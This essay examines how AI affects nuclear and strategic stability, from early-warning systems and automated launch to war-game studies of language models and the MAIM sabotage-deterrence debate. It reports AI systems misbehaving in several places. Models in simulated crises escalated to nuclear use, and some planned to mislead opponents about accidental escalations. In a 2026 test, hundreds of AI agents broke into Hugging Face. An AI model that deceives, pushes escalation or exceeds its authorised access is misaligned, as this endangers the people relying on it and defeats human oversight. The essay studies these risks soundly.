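But nobody can measure the 99 per cent figure, because no state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that developers have almost no real data on nuclear war to train such systems on, so they would have to rely heavily on simulated attacks. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on quiet days, but it may rise in a crisis, when aircraft disperse, missile units leave their bases and both sides jam each other's radars. If it rose tenfold, an alarm in the serious crisis would be right about 9 per cent of the time, but an officer who relied on the peacetime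 rate would still put the chance at 50 per cent.

### When better detection encourages a faster launch

Better detection can make both sides safer. A state with it is harder to surprise, so its rival gains less by attacking. The rival is also less likely to suffer retaliation for an attack it did not launch. AI can process far more sensor data than people can in the few minutes available, which might leave leaders more time to think. These benefits are greatest if the state's weapons would survive an attack, because its leaders can then check an alarm before responding.

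A state with vulnerable silos might instead decide that the same improvement had made launch on warning safe enough to rely on, and put off the expense of protecting its missiles. As in Schelling's warning model, better equipment could then lead to more mistaken attacks. If false alarms became 100 times rarer, but leaders acted on one in 50 of them instead of one in 10,000, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

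Officers would have good reason to trust alarms more, because at the lower rate a false one would come about once in 270 years and nobody on duty would ever have seen one. Petrov doubted his satellites in 1983 partly because they were new. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and expects it to be worse under the stress and time pressure of a crisis.

AI could also remove the safeguard of checking warnings against separate sensors, which exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If one program combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, a flaw in the program could distort the readings from every sensor at once. To catch such an error, officers would need access to the original data and enough practice to read it.

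Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time depends on what the armed forces do with the minutes saved. Hays reports that General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". A president who learns of an attack five minutes sooner can use those minutes to question the evidence, unless military planners have built the faster schedule into their launch procedures. Shanahan thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

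### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A leader may receive advice shaped by AI without knowing it. An analyst might use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence on a conventional conflict, and the summary might later influence a list of nuclear options. Shanahan considers this a more immediate danger than most people realise, and wants American officials to disclose any use of language models in assessments that support nuclear planning.

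Researchers have used war games to study what advice the models would give. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national-security experts that year, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the game had no nuclear options.

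In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate game at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Before moving, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention, which it could then ignore. Random accidents sometimes turned a nuclear move into a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

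At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated moves by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

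Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, in some of which the player's country or government faced destruction.

The models' predictions were also biased. On average, Gemini overestimated how aggressive its opponents' moves would be, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it. An adviser with Gemini's bias could create the kind of fear Schelling described, by making a leader think an attack was likely enough to justify striking first.

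### How the rules of the game affected the results

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that made the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the difference between the moves, and enough territory won the game. A strategic attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a side that struck alone could win. In reality, the victim's surviving submarines could retaliate. The game is therefore weak evidence of how models would behave when both sides have a second-strike capability.

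One scenario was specifically about the fear of a first strike. Its briefing told players that the enemy was preparing a massive preemptive attack, that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Two of the three strategic wars happened in this scenario, but a model that struck there was doing what its briefing recommended.

In another game with the same briefing, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, and it de-escalated. This shows that a model can recognise reciprocal fear even when its instructions encourage it to attack, but not how often it would. Some models also planned to take advantage of their own accidental escalations by letting the enemy think they were reckless, instead of explaining that the escalation was unintended.

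Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. They varied the country being advised and some of the wording. Each model answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

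Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of these answers. The share rises to between 8 and 23 per cent, depending on the model, if nuclear threats are also counted. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

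GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest may come from Payne's scoring, his deadlines and the hostility that built up over many turns. The two studies are too different for the later one to confirm or refute the earlier.

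The later study also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and not in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the same model might give different advice if asked again. The advice may also depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) criticises Payne for running all his games in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

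Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so we can't easily tell whether the models were more reckless than human advisers would have been. People also use nuclear weapons in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2023 experiment with military officers, officials and academics, in which some groups could exploit a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command computers. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

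An AI adviser in actual use would have specific instructions and documents, and a person would decide what to do with its advice. Neither study measured whether a model's recommendation changes a leader's mind. The results are better evidence about how to test such tools than about what would happen in a crisis. A model that recommends restraint in a calm test may not do so under a deadline, so buyers should test it many times with different deadlines, countries and wording.

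### Perimeter and the assured reply

Automatic launch is the most drastic use of AI, and the Soviet Union came close to it without AI. During the Cold War it built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Once switched on, the system monitored radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

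Perimeter could therefore make a first strike less tempting for both sides. An American attacker could not expect to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders in Moscow. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning had less reason to fire at once, because retaliation could still happen after his death. The system could not protect the missiles, so a strike that destroyed them would still have prevented retaliation.

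The drawback is that the system might launch by mistake. In an invented example, a ten-day crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of a convincing false alarm. If the alarm occurs, a leader who fears that nobody would survive to retaliate has a 20 per cent chance of launching, while a leader who knows that retaliation is assured has a 2 per cent chance. Assured retaliation would therefore cut the risk of a mistaken launch from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent.

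Suppose, however, that the automatic system has a one in 100,000 chance of launching by mistake each day. Over the ten days, this adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk, and the state is still much safer than before. But if the state left the system on for a year, it would add about 0.36 percentage points, more than the danger it removed.

Perimeter guarded against such mistakes by waiting for actual explosions and leaving the final decision to an officer. A fully automatic system would have no such officer. In 2010 automated trading programs helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the stock market within minutes, before people could intervene. The market recovered, but the mistaken destruction of a city could not be undone. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI trained on data would be harder to understand than the fixed rules of a system like Perimeter.

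In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons such as stealthy cruise missiles could leave the United States too little time to respond, and that it might need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. This argument is weaker for a country with missile submarines at sea, which can retaliate long after an attack, than for one whose leaders and weapons an enemy could destroy in a few minutes.

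### Using automatic launch as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that an aggressor could also use automation to make a threat more credible. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against any NATO country that intervened, NATO might doubt that President Putin would carry out a threat that invited retaliation. A computer programmed to launch would launch anyway. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the car.

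They tested the idea on British respondents with a story about such an invasion in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

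| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did automation make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

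In the 2023 survey, the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and this wording may explain part of the first result. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence from the later surveys because a real system might allow someone to override the computer.

Automation made Members of Parliament more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought they could more easily justify backing down to voters if the threat was automated. The survey included only 117 members, too few to settle which explanation is right.

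In all three surveys, respondents knew that the system was real and switched on. A real government would have to wonder whether Russia was bluffing, because no state would let its enemy inspect the software. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this, but argue that even a modest chance that the system exists might make a government hesitate. They describe the effects as meaningful but modest.

A system of this kind would be far more dangerous than Perimeter because it would react to signs of conventional weapons instead of nuclear explosions. If the warning system in the earlier example triggered it directly, the chance of a nuclear launch on a false alarm within thirty days would be about 3 per cent. The system would also give the threatened side a new reason to strike first. If NATO believed that the machine might fire by mistake at any moment, it might attack the machine or the missiles it controlled.

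### What promises of human control leave out

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not legally binding. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar promises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea.

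American policy goes somewhat further. Hays quotes the defence act for 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that a launch requires "positive human actions". Cotton also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, though the promise does not specify how much a person must check.

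France, Britain and the United States used a version of this wording in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, but did not mention AI. According to Shanahan, the US State Department also included it in a draft declaration on military AI but later removed it, and the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Even with a promise that a human will decide, AI can still shape what that human believes. A president who had five minutes to approve a recommendation and no way to check the evidence behind it would still be making the decision. Even Perimeter might satisfy such a promise, since an officer in a bunker had the final say. These promises also usually don't cover the sensors, intelligence software and conventional weapons that could affect a nuclear crisis.

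Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding ban on automatic nuclear launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. They also want governments to threaten sanctions against any state caught building such a system. They think a nuclear-armed state can best avoid being trapped by automated threats by strengthening its own second-strike capability. A government that trusts its forces to survive also has less reason to automate retaliation, although this would not stop a government that wanted automation in order to make threats.

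## Could a rival's lead in AI become a reason to attack?

A second-strike capability protects a state from a rival that might attack now. It is less reassuring to a government that expects its rival to build AI powerful enough to overcome that capability, or to leave every other state permanently behind. Such a government might consider attacking before then, even if its rival had no plans for war.

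A state might fear that a rival will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, neither of which exists yet. AGI usually means AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The state might worry that its rival could use either one to design still better AI and new weapons, so that a lead of a few months would keep growing.

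### Attacking now for fear of later

Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive, because the attacker expects its rival to grow stronger rather than to attack soon. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, considers this the path to war most relevant to the AI race. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power stations and individual researchers. The means could include missiles, cyberattacks, assassination and subtle sabotage.

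Suppose that a rival's project has a chance q of bringing it lasting dominance, which would cost the other state L. An attack has a chance s of stopping the project, and costs the attacker c in retaliation and the risk of a wider war. Attacking is better than waiting when

q × s × L > c.

If L is 1, c is 0.2 and s is 80 per cent, the state gains by attacking once it puts the chance of dominance above 25 per cent.

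The decision to attack therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to fall behind. James Fearon, in another chapter of the same volume, argues that AGI would not let its owner safely invade or coerce a state with well-designed nuclear forces, because the threatened state could always raise the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, L is much smaller. With L at 0.3, the state in the example would attack only if it thought the chance of dominance was above 83 per cent. If AI made a disarming strike possible, L would be large again.

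Leaders' beliefs about L matter more than its true value. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, lists as its first premise that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. Mueller is less sure. He thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies develop it first, then copy their work and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

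Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of a preventive war to be low. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In the more likely case, the attacker would be the leading state, which might by then have better means of attack and would know more about what it stood to lose.

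### How the fear becomes mutual

A preventive motive can start on one side only, but the leading state will probably notice it. If that state expects sabotage, it can guard or hide its project, or attack the people and computers that would carry out the sabotage. Mueller includes such attacks in a strategy he calls "protect and preempt", and warns that it could lead to a major war.

Suppose the leader would lose 0.6 if its project were sabotaged. Disabling the follower's hackers first would halve that loss, but would itself bring a loss of 0.1. The leader would therefore gain by attacking first if it put the chance of sabotage above one third. The follower would then have strong evidence that it was right to worry, because a state that was already pulling ahead had attacked it. Even if the leader only hid its work, the follower could no longer see how far the project had got and might assume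 the worst.

The problem then resembles Schelling's example of an armed householder and burglar, since each side has a defensive reason to act first. But the householder and burglar would both be safe if they could prove that neither meant to shoot. The leader in AI cannot reassure its rival so easily, because even if its present intentions are peaceful, it cannot prove how a later government would use a permanent advantage.

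### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that the threat of sabotage could keep this rivalry in check. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would wait while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished.

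Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A bid for dominance would be "met with preventive sabotage", so states would have little reason to make one. They think this threat arises without any agreement, because states already have the motive and the means. They propose ways to make it more orderly, and combine deterrence with limits on the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and investment to keep the United States competitive.

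For the threat to keep the peace, four conditions have to hold:

1. each side can see enough of the other's progress to recognise a bid for dominance;
2. both sides understand roughly which steps would bring sabotage;
3. the project remains possible to disable; and
4. sabotage can stay limited instead of leading to war.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, but under MAIM a state threatens to disable a project before anyone has used it for an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call MAIM preemption, although most of it would be preventive under the usual distinction. The comparison is also of limited help because Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

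### Seeing the project and knowing where the line is

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the photographs do not show what the chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit.

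Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whatever strategy states adopted. This is true, but a strategy that relies on well-timed sabotage needs better intelligence than one that does not. They suggest that states could eventually verify where AI chips are and let AI systems help inspect data centres. A state would have to admit the inspectors while still competing, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give it a reason to agree.

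*Superintelligence Strategy* sets the threshold for sabotage at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. Research in which people merely use AI would not count. The distinction is clear in principle, but a government could stay just short of the threshold by keeping a few people in charge of work that AI had almost entirely taken over.

In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis writes that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line, a credible threat and a consequence that makes crossing the line unattractive. He also objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts allow months or years. If spies needed two months to confirm that a recursion had begun, a year-long recursion would leave ten months to respond, but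 a two-week one would end before they could confirm it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it must be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. But a government might not know when a rival's research had become fully automatic, as it would if its own grid went down, so a vague threshold would add to uncertainty about the facts.

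In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 RAND essay, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single threshold. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and arrive much earlier in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need time to make new products. If so, there would be no obvious moment to attack, and less reason to attack at all. However, if Pimpale is right that sabotage works only early, a government would have to act while the evidence was weakest.

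### Disabling a project without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are now vulnerable. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

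Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Mueller and Iskander Rehman, made the opposite case in March 2025, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. As with hunting submarines, the chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of targets grows. If a project could continue from any one of 20 sites, saboteurs with an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each one would have only about a 12 per cent chance of stopping the project.

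The two arguments concern different kinds of success. Destroying a country's AI industry would take a large war, but delaying one training run might take only one well-placed intruder. A flaw in software that all 20 sites used could also stop them all at once. Delay would be enough if it gave the follower time to catch up or negotiate, though the follower might have to cause another delay the next year.

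States could most credibly threaten the milder forms of sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks and, if these fail, to physical attacks on data centres. Mueller thinks that nuclear arsenals would do much to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, but little to prevent small or ambiguous ones. A government would therefore be most afraid to carry out the attacks most likely to stop a determined rival.

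A threat also has to persuade the target to give something up. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a Chinese threat could restrain the United States only if Washington preferred slowing its AI development to risking war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state facing firm and repeated warnings to hold back. But a government might continue if it thought its rival was bluffing or found second place intolerable.

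Covert sabotage is a poor warning because the victim may mistake a failed training run for an ordinary technical fault and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of failure is discouraging whatever its source. They also say that an early attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but this works only if the rival realises that it was attacked and why. If the rival also learns who was responsible, it can retaliate against them.

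Where a state puts its data centres also affects the risk of escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend remote sites, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. Remote sites also make an attack easier to order. Mueller notes that a state could instead make its warnings more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attack there would be more likely to lead to retaliation.

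### Would vulnerable data centres make both sides safer?

Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted both superpowers to protect their means of retaliation, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires states to leave their most advanced AI projects exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which left both superpowers' cities exposed to attack.

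The comparison works if a data centre is like a city, which is valuable to its owner but threatens no one. It works less well if the data centre runs cyberweapons or helps to direct a war, because it is then like a missile in an exposed silo, and its owner has a reason to use it before losing it. The same building might do civilian research one month and military work the next, so an enemy could not be sure whether it was more like a city or a missile.

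Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing, concealing and defending their own and keeping the ability to retaliate if the other side broke its promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to make the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict without slowing American progress.

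Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a state kept doing this and refused to negotiate, they would take it as confirmation that its intentions were hostile. That inference is doubtful, because a state also has ordinary reasons to protect its AI, such as the threat from criminals, terrorists and thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, before Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller published their alternatives.

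Both sides of this argument may be right, but about different times. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival's project will bring dominance. As before, the follower would lose 1 from its rival's dominance and 0.2 from attacking. It can attack now, or wait a year, learn whether the project will bring dominance, and attack only if it will. For simplicity, suppose also that the project will not be finished within that year. The table shows what the follower gains from each choice, compared with never attacking.

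| State of the project | Chance of success now | Chance of success next year | Gain from attacking now | Gain from waiting to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays vulnerable | 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Well protected by next year | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Already well protected | 20% | 20% | −0.14 | 0 |

If the project stays vulnerable, the follower does best to wait, and seven times in ten it finds no reason to attack. This is the benefit MAIM's supporters have in mind. If the project is already well protected, the follower has no reason to attack, as Mazarr hopes. The danger comes when the follower sees protection being built, because it has to attack before it knows whether the threat is real. In Schelling's calculation about missile numbers, the move towards large forces on both sides was similarly unsafe, even though having them was safe.

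A state that wants to protect its projects would therefore do better to build the protection in from the start, or to let its rivals protect theirs at the same pace. The kinds of attack the protection stopped would also matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Good security against hackers could thus remove a frightened rival's less violent options, leaving it to choose between accepting the other state's lead and starting a war.

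### Slowing the race, hurrying the crisis

A credible threat of sabotage could improve arms-race stability by making bids for dominance less rewarding. RAND researchers have modelled a state's decision to speed up as a trade-off between the advantage of reaching AGI first and the risks of trying. Suppose success would be worth 0.4 to a state, and the expense and danger of trying would amount to 0.1. The state would try if nobody interfered. If rivals stopped four attempts in five, the expected benefit would fall to 0.08, which is less than 0.1, so trying would no longer be worthwhile.

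The RAND critics replied in 2025 that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. On that view the 0.1 disappears, and even a one-in-five chance of success is worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can help even if it does not stop the race. It could steer states away from the riskiest methods, and a state that pressed on would have to divert money from research to protection. But the threat could also speed up the race, because a state that expected sabotage later would want to finish first, and each side would invest in better means of attack.

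In a crisis, the same threat gives both sides a reason to act early. The follower might fear that it would soon lose its chance to sabotage the project, and the leader might want to disable the saboteurs before they began. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

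This crisis would differ from a nuclear one in two reassuring ways. Governments would usually have days or months to decide, rather than the half hour a missile takes to arrive. A state that lost its best data centre would still have its cities and nuclear weapons. Much of this reassurance would disappear if a government thought its rival's AI was about to make its own nuclear forces vulnerable. It might then put those forces on higher alert, which the rival could mistake for preparation for a nuclear attack.

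### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have begun to deal with one part of the problem, the risk that an accident will look like an attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American limits on technology exports. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw American proposals to restrict any capability as "a trap". Biden and Xi still made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons that November, but the Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into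 computer systems.

After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel on 25 September 2026, and China's State Council confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. They are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the agreement is not specifically about the superintelligence that worries Hendrycks. Both governments promised another exchange of views, by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

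That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The channel would let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as serious enough to report, or what would happen after a warning.

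Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a test. If they had broken into a Chinese government laboratory instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for deliberate sabotage, though a quick American warning might have prevented that.

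The warning would help only if Beijing believed it. A state that had sabotaged a rival's project would also want to call the sabotage an accident, so the American government would need evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. Those records might reveal how America's best models worked. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information. Each government would also have to require its companies to report incidents so that it could warn the other.

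Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the arrangement to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage while China believes it can still catch up. The announced terms do not limit AI development, provide for inspections or rule out sabotage. They could prevent an attack caused by a misunderstanding, but not one launched because a government correctly believed it was losing the race.
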